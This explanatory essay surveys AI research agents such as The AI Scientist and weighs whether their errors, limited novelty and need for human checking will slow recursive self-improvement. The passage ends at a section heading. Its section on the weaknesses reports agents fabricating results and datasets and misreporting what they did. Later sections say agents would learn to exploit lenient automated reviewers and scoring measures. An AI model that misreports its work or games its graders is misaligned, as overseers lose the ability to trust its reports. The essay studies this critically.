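# Errors, limited novelty and the need for human checking in AI research agents, and whether they will hold back self-improvement

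## Research agents, their three weaknesses and the self-improvement loop

A research agent is a language model that plans a study, writes and runs the code for it, and writes up the results, over many steps and with little human help. The software around the model, called its harness, gives it tools and a memory of what it has tried, and runs it in a loop. Most of the agents discussed here study machine learning, where the experiments run entirely on a computer. The agents are themselves built using machine learning, so an agent that became good enough at it could help build its own successor, and the successor could help more with the next one. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

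Research agents have three weaknesses that are relevant to self-improvement. They misreport what they did, they seldom produce ideas that experts find new, and people have to check their work before anyone can rely on it. Some researchers expect these weaknesses to last and to slow self-improvement. Others expect better models to remove them soon. A third view is that AI research will speed up even while they remain.

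Usage of the terms varies. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes an AI scientific assistant, which supports single activities under close human direction, from an agentic scientific system, which plans and carries out a whole computational workflow. He reserves "AI Scientist" for a machine that also revises its hypotheses based on its results. His prime example is Adam, a robot from the 2000s that studied yeast genetics. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and updated the probability of each hypothesis. The best-known system of the language-model era is called The AI Scientist, but King discusses it among the agentic systems.

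### One project, from question to paper

The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and its university partners released The AI Scientist in August 2024. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe in detail one of the system's projects, which used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the underlying model.

People gave the system a starting template, a small working program that trains a diffusion model (a network that learns to turn random noise into data) on four two-dimensional datasets. The system then prompted the language model for research directions and stored them in an archive. In the sixth round, the model proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, with a learned weight to balance them. It scored its own idea 9 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty, and labelled it novel after searching Semantic Scholar, a database of papers.

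A coding assistant called Aider then edited the template, ran an experiment, took notes and planned the next one. The harness allowed five rounds, and up to four repair attempts whenever a run crashed. The system used the notes and plots to fill in a conference layout section by section, searched for references and produced an 11-page paper. An automated reviewer built on GPT-4o scored the paper 5 overall and recommended rejection. The system's papers cost about $10 to $15 each.

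Much of this worked. Lu and colleagues checked the main results against the experimental logs and found that they matched, including a 12.8% fall in error on the dinosaur data. But the code contained a fault that the write-up did not mention. The local branch was supposed to process an enlarged version of the input, but the code in effect did not enlarge it. The new network still outperformed the old one, though possibly not for the reason given in the write-up. Lu and colleagues compared the system's performance to that of an early-stage researcher who can execute an idea competently but may not understand why it succeeds.

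The next version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), writes its own starting code instead of using the template, then explores a tree of experiments. Each node holds a script and its results. If the script crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it. A language model picks the most promising of the other nodes to refine. The team sent three of the resulting papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

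### What the reviewers' verdict showed

The acceptance showed that an early-2025 system could produce a short paper that passed human review, with nobody editing its code, results or text. We can infer little from it about how often this would happen, because people chose three ideas from a pool of about forty, ran each several times with different random seeds, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues disclose this selection and say they wanted to see whether at least one paper could pass.

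Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) published an account of the project, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, in *Nature* in March 2026. They argued that the filtering affected only the cost, since the system would have produced the same papers without it, along with others. The same papers would have appeared, but the argument leaves out the work of finding the good ones, which people did in this case and which is a fair part of a senior researcher's job.

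The workshop also had a low bar, accepting 70% of submissions against 32% at the main conference. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard. Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning quoted in *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026), pointed out that not every scientist regards such workshop papers as properly peer-reviewed.

The *Nature* article also reports that the papers' scores rise when newer models run in the same harness, from GPT-4 up to models of mid-2025. But the scores come from a lenient automated reviewer. On papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in training, it accepted 52% of those that the conference had rejected. Human reviewers accepted 17% in an experiment at another conference. The automated reviewer wrongly rejected fewer good papers than the human reviewers did, so its balanced accuracy of 66%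 equals theirs. Still, because it accepts about half of the rejected papers, its scores are weak evidence of whether the science improved or only the prose.

### The three weaknesses

**Untrue reports.** An agent can fabricate a result, source or piece of work, or misattribute a real number to the wrong experiment, metric or run. The dual-scale paper contains a harmless fabrication. It says the runs used V100 chips, but they used H100s, and the agent had no way of knowing which. The same paper describes a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% "improvement".

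Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues found more serious problems when they gave research tasks to two systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies of 95% and 100% on data to which the researchers had added so much noise that such scores were impossible. Both systems seem at times to have invented a dataset and run the analysis on it, but named the original dataset in the final report. The study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), lists four errors such systems make, all of which human researchers can make too: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact.

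**Lack of novelty.** To be novel, a contribution must be new to experts in the field, not just look new. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used the 2024 system to research the energy use of recommender systems. The ideas it labelled novel included micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a standard way of training a model on small portions of data at a time. They blamed the system's literature review, which amounted to keyword search. The 2024 preprint gives similar evidence of a weak novelty check, since Claude passed 49 of the 51 ideas in the diffusion project as novel.

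Stricter novelty checks can also reject original ideas. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited seven existing checks and found that those which rejected the most unoriginal proposals also tended to reject ideas that human researchers later published. Their own check, which compares a proposal with earlier work claim by claim, caught 97% of disguised published papers and wrongly rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas. In the disguise test, though, the original paper was in a pool of at most twenty candidates, and finding it in the whole literature is harder. Such a check also detects only whether someone has had the idea before, not whether the idea is any good.

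**The need for human validation.** Validating a result means establishing that it is true, that the recorded work supports it and that it is worth building on. Reading the text is not enough, as the accepted workshop paper shows. Yamada and colleagues checked its code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so a network might have scored well partly by remembering answers. Neither of the two reviews they print mentions the overlap.

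*CodeScientist* (2025), which describes another research agent, also reports that some results turn out to be untrue on closer inspection of the code, and that finding them takes a great deal of human effort. The system relied on people at five steps. In a pilot without them, 100 ideas yielded 2 candidate discoveries that passed an internal review.

Volume makes the problem worse. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of developments through June 2026, cite a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If one person needed a working day to check each paper's code and logs carefully, checking all 100 would take about five months. Kong and colleagues conclude that agents are strongest on structured tasks with an external check and remain fragile on new ideas and scientific judgement. They also find that, at every stage of research, agents produce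 plausible work faster than they can show it to be right.

More truthful agents would make validation easier, but some would still be needed, because a completely accurate report can describe an experiment that nobody should build on.

### Helping researchers, or running without them

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, reports the findings of a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The report counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation of that research. This ranges from a person using a model as a tool to full automation, where AI systems drive the entire process. In one example of tool use, a participant from an AI company had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments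 for future models, far more than he could have built himself.

The AI Scientist was far from fully automated, even in its own small domain. The 2024 preprint describes a loop that could "in principle" continue indefinitely, with finished papers and their reviews feeding the next round of ideas. In its experiments, however, the team generated all the ideas before any reviews came in, because this was faster and cheaper. The results also did not improve Claude, the language model that produced them, because a better way to draw two-dimensional dinosaurs does not make a better language model. The self-improvement loop would close only if an agent's findings were true, mattered for frontier models, and were used to train the next one.

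However, recursive self-improvement does not require removing people from the research. A laboratory whose staff use this year's model to build next year's already has a self-improvement loop. The important quantity is then the AI-attributable acceleration, which is the part of any rise in the rate of AI progress that comes from using AI in research rather than from more chips or staff.

### The bottleneck formula

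Suppose that a research project takes one unit of time and that AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*. That share now takes *p*/*s*. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. The project as a whole therefore goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law from computer science, which Toner and colleagues use as one model of AI research. If *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 units, making it about 3.6 times faster. The human share of 0.2 remains however large *s* becomes, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. If the human share falls to 5%, the limit rises to 20.

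| Human share (1 − p) | Speed-up at s = 10 | Speed-up at s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

At a human share of 20%, raising the AI's speed from 10 to 100 times adds little to the overall speed-up. Cutting the human share to 5% nearly doubles the speed-up, even if the AI gets no faster. The three weaknesses matter so much to the argument because they help determine how much of the work stays with people. A ceiling of 5 is low only by comparison with an explosion, since doing five years of research in one would still be an enormous change.

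*p* is a share of the time the work took before AI. In the example, people account for 0.2 of the remaining 0.28 units, or 71%. A laboratory whose staff spend most of their day on judgement and checking may therefore be working several times faster than it did before.

The formula makes assumptions that may not hold for research. It treats the shares as fixed and the steps as sequential, and it assumes that a laboratory cannot make up for scarce judgement with plentiful experiments, though in practice it sometimes can. Testing fifty mediocre ideas cheaply may achieve as much as carefully choosing one good idea, in which case the formula understates the gain. It overstates the gain when AI creates extra work. If checking the agents' output adds a tenth of the original project time, the gain falls from 3.6 to 2.6 and its ceiling from 5 to 3.3.

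Toner and colleagues compare Amdahl's law with three other pictures, each of which departs from it at a specific point. In the "explosion" picture, the human share of the work doesn't stay fixed but falls to zero, because faster progress soon automates the remaining bottlenecks. In the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, which restores the human share as fast as AI reduces it. In the "fizzle", automation continues but adds too little new capability to sustain the process, and the technology levels off. Amdahl's law cannot describe a fizzle because it measures only how fast the work gets done and doesn't account for its value.

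### Three claims in one

The view that the weaknesses will limit near-term self-improvement combines three claims: that the weaknesses are real, that they limit the pace, and that they will last. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

The easiest question to test is whether these weaknesses are real. Researchers can compare agents' reports with their logs, have experts grade ideas without knowing their source, and count the errors that remain after review. The cases above do this for systems from 2024 and 2025, but they don't show whether agents of late 2026 have the same weaknesses.

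Some errors by research agents slow progress more than others. A wrong chip name doesn't delay a laboratory, while leaked test data can set it back months if others build on the result. How much errors hold back self-improvement depends largely on how much of AI progress consists of tasks whose success a fixed metric, test or proof can decide automatically. On such tasks an agent can be wrong nine times out of ten and still be useful, because the check filters out the failures. There is no such filter in open-ended research, where someone must also decide what to test and what would count as an answer.

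Finding out whether the weaknesses will last requires following them across generations of models and extrapolating. In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues expect that many implementation bugs may soon disappear, but they warn that confident falsehoods have proved stubborn and could persist. They do not know whether AI systems can make great conceptual leaps.

Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed mainly about the second and third claims. Toner and colleagues treat it as common ground that current systems have well-known weaknesses that limit their use. Participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off short of human performance in at least some key areas. Each group could explain evidence that seemed to count against its view. For instance, models in mid-2025 struggled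 to operate a mouse and keyboard. Those expecting a plateau saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress blamed a shortage of good software tools, which they thought would soon pass. When AI took over another task, those expecting a plateau could reply that AI was taking over the tasks that are unusually easy to specify and assess, so progress on them only brought the plateau closer.

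Toner and colleagues infer that new data may not settle the dispute in advance. That seems right about whether the weaknesses will last, but too pessimistic about whether they limit the pace now, which a laboratory could find out from its own records. The report suggests looking at how often people review or correct the agents' work, and whether researchers keep having to take on new tasks that are hard to automate. Evidence is hardest to get on the most advanced research skills, those above engineering and running experiments. When the report appeared, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for coming up with research ideas or setting a research strategy, and they warned that data on such skills may arrive only shortly before full automation does.

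## The view that the weaknesses will last and hold self-improvement back

This view comes in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, language models are the wrong kind of system for original research, no matter how much training they get. In the weak form, they are useful for research and will become more so, but friction will prevent runaway self-improvement. The best-known defenders of something like the strong form are Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert and the technology forecaster Ramez Naam defend versions of the weak one. The last four all accept that AI already helps people build better AI.

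### The strong form

LeCun has long argued that a system trained to predict text does not learn a model of the world good enough to foresee the effects of its actions, and so cannot plan well. Marcus holds that neural networks will not reason reliably until engineers combine them with explicit symbols and rules. If either is right, a research agent's poor judgement comes from the kind of system it is, and a larger model of the same kind will have the same problem.

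Marcus has also criticized the forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI agents that take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus called it a work of fiction and complained that it gives no argument for one of its central premises, that superhuman AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

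A more specific worry is that models will increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that rare kinds of content could then disappear, leaving later models repetitive and less capable of novelty. They list this "model collapse" among risks that they describe as deliberately exaggerated. A laboratory can reduce the danger by training only on outputs that have passed a test or proof checker, but filtering for correctness does not restore variety.

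The strong form of this view has become harder to defend since OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Naam himself expects AI to far exceed people in fields where machines can check the answers. Language models may be unable to judge which questions are worth asking, but they could still help people find a different kind of system that can.

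### Judgement that nobody can score cheaply

The main argument for the weak form has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever its trainers can score.
2. Nobody can cheaply score the choice of a research question, or the recognition that an approach has reached a dead end.
3. Further training therefore improves agents' engineering faster than their judgement.
4. AI progress needs that judgement, so people must keep supplying it, and they limit the pace.

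In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes a training method in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training then makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. This method suits code and mathematics, but he does not think it follows that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports two shadow evaluations in which agents engineered their experiments competently but gave up on promising directions and persisted with poor ones.

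The argument fails if practice on scored tasks also improves skills that nobody scores. Laboratories have tried hard to achieve this. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026), a blog post from August, claims that they have had little success so far, and that models which solve very hard problems still show worse judgement than an intern in many areas of software engineering. This is one observer's assessment of the models of mid-2026.

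Others deny that research judgement is so hard to score. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith (2026) quotes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, compares AI research to mathematics. He argues that in both fields, great persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring areas produce many easy gains, and the results can be checked. Wherever models have practised for thousands of rounds on problems with checkable answers, they have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

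Patel's reply is strongest for research whose outcome a computer can measure, such as a cheaper way to train a model to the same score, and weakest where an expert has to decide whether the question was worth asking. A test suite can mark a program in seconds. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and experts then had to read the papers. A leading laboratory can afford the millions of dollars that a thousand such rounds would cost, but it would find it much harder to get a thousand careful verdicts from people who have spent months on the question.

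Even if the third step is true, it may give the conclusion little support, because judgement can improve more slowly than engineering and still become good enough. Commercial priorities do favour engineering. Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the industry now concentrates on coding and AI research rather than on general intelligence. But the same companies will have strong reason to train for research judgement if a lack of it starts to hold them back. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open how quickly targeted training and better harnesses could remove the limitations they found.

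They also leave open whether self-improvement depends on open-ended research. They expect rapid progress on anything that can be clearly measured, such as the speed and efficiency of existing systems, but do not expect this to add up to broad self-improvement. They add that solving one bottleneck often exposes another. For example, few people saw how important good reinforcement learning environments and the energy supply of data centres would be until progress depended on them.

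Kapoor and Narayanan expect that if many bottlenecks remain, Amdahl's law will keep the overall speed-up small, even if AI does its share of the work a hundred times faster. This is true if people must still do half of the original work, because the whole would then go only about twice as fast. But if people must do only a fifth of it, the whole would go nearly five times as fast, which is a substantial gain.

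### Lambert's frictions

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that runaway self-improvement would require models to keep improving themselves in a closed loop, with larger gains in each generation than in the last and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. He made a similar case against *AI 2027* in *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025).

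One friction is that agents can automate only narrow research. Lambert's example is autoresearch, a tool released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets agents run experiments to lower a model's test loss. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and lowering it does not guarantee that people will find the model more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. He says the best researchers make many ideas work together, which takes a different skill from improving one number.

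Scoring agents on dozens of measures would help, but someone would still have to choose the measures and decide how much each one counts, and agents would learn to exploit whatever the measures left out.

Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert writes that loss and repetition increase as more agents work on a problem. Salvaggio's explanation is that the agents are usually copies of one model with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas.

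Events since March 2026 have weakened this objection. According to *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026), OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages, and these models can organise themselves into teams. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), Ethan Mollick admits he was wrong to expect that people would have to design such organisations. The Navier–Stokes run used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours.

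Naam answers in a follow-up essay from October 2026, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that the number of agents in a successful run does not show how much the additional ones contributed. To find out, researchers would have to run the same problem with a hundred agents, then a thousand, and compare the results. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems flatten quickly as the team grows. He accepts that many agents can solve many separate problems faster. The dispute is therefore partly about how much AI progress consists of thousands of small, independent improvements and how much depends on a few hard ideas.

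The last friction Lambert describes is organisational. People decide which projects receive computing power, and they are unlikely to give agents billions of dollars' worth of it to use unsupervised. By comparison, the optimisation work that agents did in early 2026 cost less than $1 million a day. Lambert thinks this friction will never disappear, but he calls it minor. Companies impose this limit by choice, so one that trusted its agents or feared a competitor could relax it.

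Lambert also draws on the "complexity brake", an older idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, which holds that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The passage Lambert quotes about Allen also mentions a separate study, which found that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are a poor guide to AI research, since they also depend on law and business strategy. Better evidence comes from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises. They find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

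Lambert expects AI to automate much of the engineering and then basic model research, including some decisions about architecture, and thinks the results might meet a common definition of artificial general intelligence. But he doubts that agents will discover the next major approach, such as a way for models to keep learning after training.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Runaway self-improvement is still possible as ideas get harder to find, provided that AI's ability to find them improves faster than the difficulty grows. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than it is today to sustain itself.

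Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of such a loop. AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and better algorithms allow the same chips to run more AI researchers. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *R* the number of AI researchers. A common way to write the growth rate of *A* is

growth rate ∝ R^λ / A^β

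Here λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Since *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

Much therefore depends on λ. According to Naam, the model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which makes λ equal to 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times, which makes λ about 1.4. Naam thinks the evidence on teams of agents points to logarithmic returns or worse, where each tenfold increase in agents adds at most the same gain. In that case, any steady rise in difficulty eventually outweighs the extra agents.

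His other evidence comes from inside OpenAI. In the first seven months of 2026, its models completed research tasks without human help 80% of the time only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes or less. A leading model reached the same success rate on three-hour coding tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI also used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments grows as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the experiments would take over a thousand times as many tokens.

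These figures support the claim that activity is a poor measure of progress, but they are an unreliable basis for estimating the loop's strength. A shortage of chips can limit the number of experiments however good the agents are, and a count of experiments doesn't show whether agents helped researchers choose better ones. Researchers may also step in to save time on a task the agent would eventually have finished. Naam calls his calibration tentative and acknowledges that the OpenAI and METR tasks are not directly comparable.

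The time each round of self-improvement takes is a separate limit. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if that time rapidly approaches zero, which cannot happen if every new generation requires weeks of training. However, Ord also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so growth could still be very rapid under this limit.

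### What would change their minds

Kapoor and Narayanan call their findings tentative, note that their known position could influence their work, and want people who disagree with them to join future studies. They plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models, and to track how much progress on checkable tasks advances AI as a whole. They say everyone should expect dramatic gains if the remaining bottlenecks prove easy to remove, but they do not say what result would change their minds.

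Naam writes that he could be wrong, as other forecasters who underestimated AI have been, and promises to revise his estimate as the data change. A major conceptual breakthrough, or evidence that returns to AI research were increasing, would count against his view. Lambert doesn't say explicitly what would prove him wrong, but agents that discovered a new paradigm would contradict his central prediction.

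Faster progress alone would not refute the weak form. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) quotes METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at about twice its earlier rate. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid gains on such tasks, and a doubled rate is not yet runaway improvement. Progress that kept accelerating while a laboratory's chips and staff stayed the same would be stronger evidence against the weak form.

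## The view that scaling and better agents will remove the weaknesses

Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expect research agents to overcome most of their present weaknesses. They accept much of what the sceptics say about today's agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's model, Claude, still does much worse than people when it has to choose its own goals. The two sides disagree about whether more computing power, longer training and better agents will close that gap.

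### What the laboratories and forecasters argue

Favaro and Clark compare Claude's development to a career. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced ones work out how to reach a goal they are given, and the most senior decide which problems deserve attention. Favaro and Clark think that Claude has largely mastered the first two stages and that the third may not be fundamentally different. They write that research taste "might be just another AI capability", one that models fail at for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles.

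They also think AI progress needs less insight than people suppose. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. Lambert, by contrast, thinks the hard part is making many such small changes work together.

Favaro and Clark concede that more computing power and data might never produce the judgement of a great researcher. They consider this unlikely because every capability they can measure, including soft ones such as code quality, has kept improving along the same curve. However, the sceptics are talking about abilities that nobody can measure easily, and those are the least likely to be among the capabilities Favaro and Clark measured.

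By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two targets in October 2025, an intern-level research assistant and then a "legitimate AI researcher". He called them the core of the company's research programme. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached the first target with an "intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sceptics doubt that the second will follow. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone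 on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents were still rarely doing high-level planning in August, according to OpenAI's own usage data, which shows that the remaining gap is large.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was unwilling in March 2026 to let a model "take the reins" and design a complex system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. In September he wrote that OpenAI strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, according to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026).

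In the AI Futures Project's scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, skill at coding is enough to set off the acceleration of AI research, and agents do not need good judgement at the start. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (November 2026), is less confident than the group that full automation of AI research will come in 2027, but thinks it would be a mistake to rule it out.

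### Commercial interests and calls to slow down

The laboratories benefit if people believe their claims. Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public when it published its June essay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Investors have reason to pay more for a company whose product may soon do its researchers' work. Much of the evidence also comes from internal records, and some of the tests used Claude to grade Claude. The AI Futures Project sells no model, though one member of the original team, Jonas Vollmer, worked at a fund that had invested early in Anthropic.

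Yet several people who hold this view want the process slowed. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on improving the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

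These requests make it harder to dismiss the view as marketing, although caution can also benefit a company financially. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the waiting period. The requests also make the forecasts harder to test, because if laboratories slow down on purpose, disappointing progress in 2027 will not show that the weaknesses were to blame.

### The bitter lesson

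One argument for this view comes from the history of AI. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human expertise into their programs, only for general methods that used more computing power to do better. He called this the bitter lesson. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs that relied on human knowledge of strategy. The same happened in Go and image recognition.

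An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, sees no reason why AI research should be an exception to the pattern of stronger models no longer needing the structure engineers build around them. On this reading, the fixed stages, templates and novelty checks in research agents are temporary, and stronger models will do better without them.

Some recent experience fits this view. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University describe giving groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a short statement of scope, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. The agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and succeeded where the researchers' own earlier tools had failed. Gusev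 and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of the work they had checked, but they had not checked all of it and do not claim that all of it is new.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also argue that when a test finds a weakness in one model, it tells us about the model tested and the time of the test, and cannot settle what later systems will manage. This is a good reason to be wary of judging newer models by old failures. Taken too far, though, the argument would let anyone dismiss every failure as out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira also acknowledge that the trend could stop.

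The bitter lesson applies only where a general method has something to optimise. The rules of chess determine who won, and image-recognition systems learned from pictures that people had labelled. Sceptics reply that no such signal exists for research judgement. Defenders can answer that language models learned to translate and to explain jokes largely by predicting text, without being scored on either skill. Research judgement may be harder to learn this way, because published papers usually leave out abandoned attempts and the reasons for abandoning them, and much of a researcher's judgement goes into deciding what to abandon. Records of agents' own projects could fill some of this gap if someone can tell which of the agents' decisions were good.

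Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares AI research to mathematics, as Patel does, but argues from recent progress. Models that cannot yet run a medium-sized internet company have still helped Anthropic double its rate of progress, by METR's estimate. But Anthropic's staff were choosing the research directions at the time, so the doubling doesn't show that the models had acquired judgement, or that the work didn't require it.

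Even if Sutton's lesson holds for research, it doesn't establish how soon general methods will overtake hand-built ones. Hand-built methods often perform better for years first, and human judgement could remain a bottleneck for just as long.

### Ways to train judgement

The simplest way laboratories could try to create the missing signal is to reward an agent only for the final result of a long task. Suppose an agent has a week to cut the cost of training a small model. An agent that drops a bad approach on the first day will usually finish with a better result than one that sticks with it until the sixth, so training the agent on final results reinforces the decision to stop even though nobody graded it. The drawback is that a week of work yields a single score, which has to be spread over thousands of decisions.

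A rubric gives more detailed feedback. An expert writes a list of criteria, such as whether the agent tuned the baseline fairly or tested the obvious alternative explanation. A model then marks the work on each criterion. If *s*ᵢ is the mark for criterion *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight, the reward is

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

One rubric can be used to grade thousands of attempts, so each hour of expert time covers much more work. In a third method, engineers replace the rubric with a reviewer model trained on past human verdicts to predict what an expert would think of new work.

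All of these methods work only if higher scores still mean better research after an agent has trained hard to raise them. A sceptic can point to the automated reviewer in the *Nature* article, which accepted about half the papers that a conference had rejected. An agent trained against such a reviewer could learn to write the kind of papers it wrongly accepts. Specific rubrics are harder to fool, but they require an expert who already knows what would count as a good answer. On a new question, knowing what would count is part of the judgement the agent was supposed to learn.

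Anthropic has tried to measure judgement using hindsight. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. Each model proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

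In these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time overall only if the researcher had chosen badly in over two-thirds of cases. The rise from 51% to 64% still gives this view some support, although with 129 cases chance could account for several of those points.

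The same approach might supply a training signal, since laboratories hold records of many research sessions with known outcomes. It would work best for spotting mistakes, because the records show what the researcher's choice led to, while the judge can only estimate the result of the model's alternative.

Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Noahpinion, an economics blog, treats the rise as a sign of improving research taste, but calls the evidence less clear than for software engineering. Anthropic's example of such a task is finding out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude had to work out how to find the fault, but this took less judgement than open-ended research does because anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped.

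### Many attempts and a good filter

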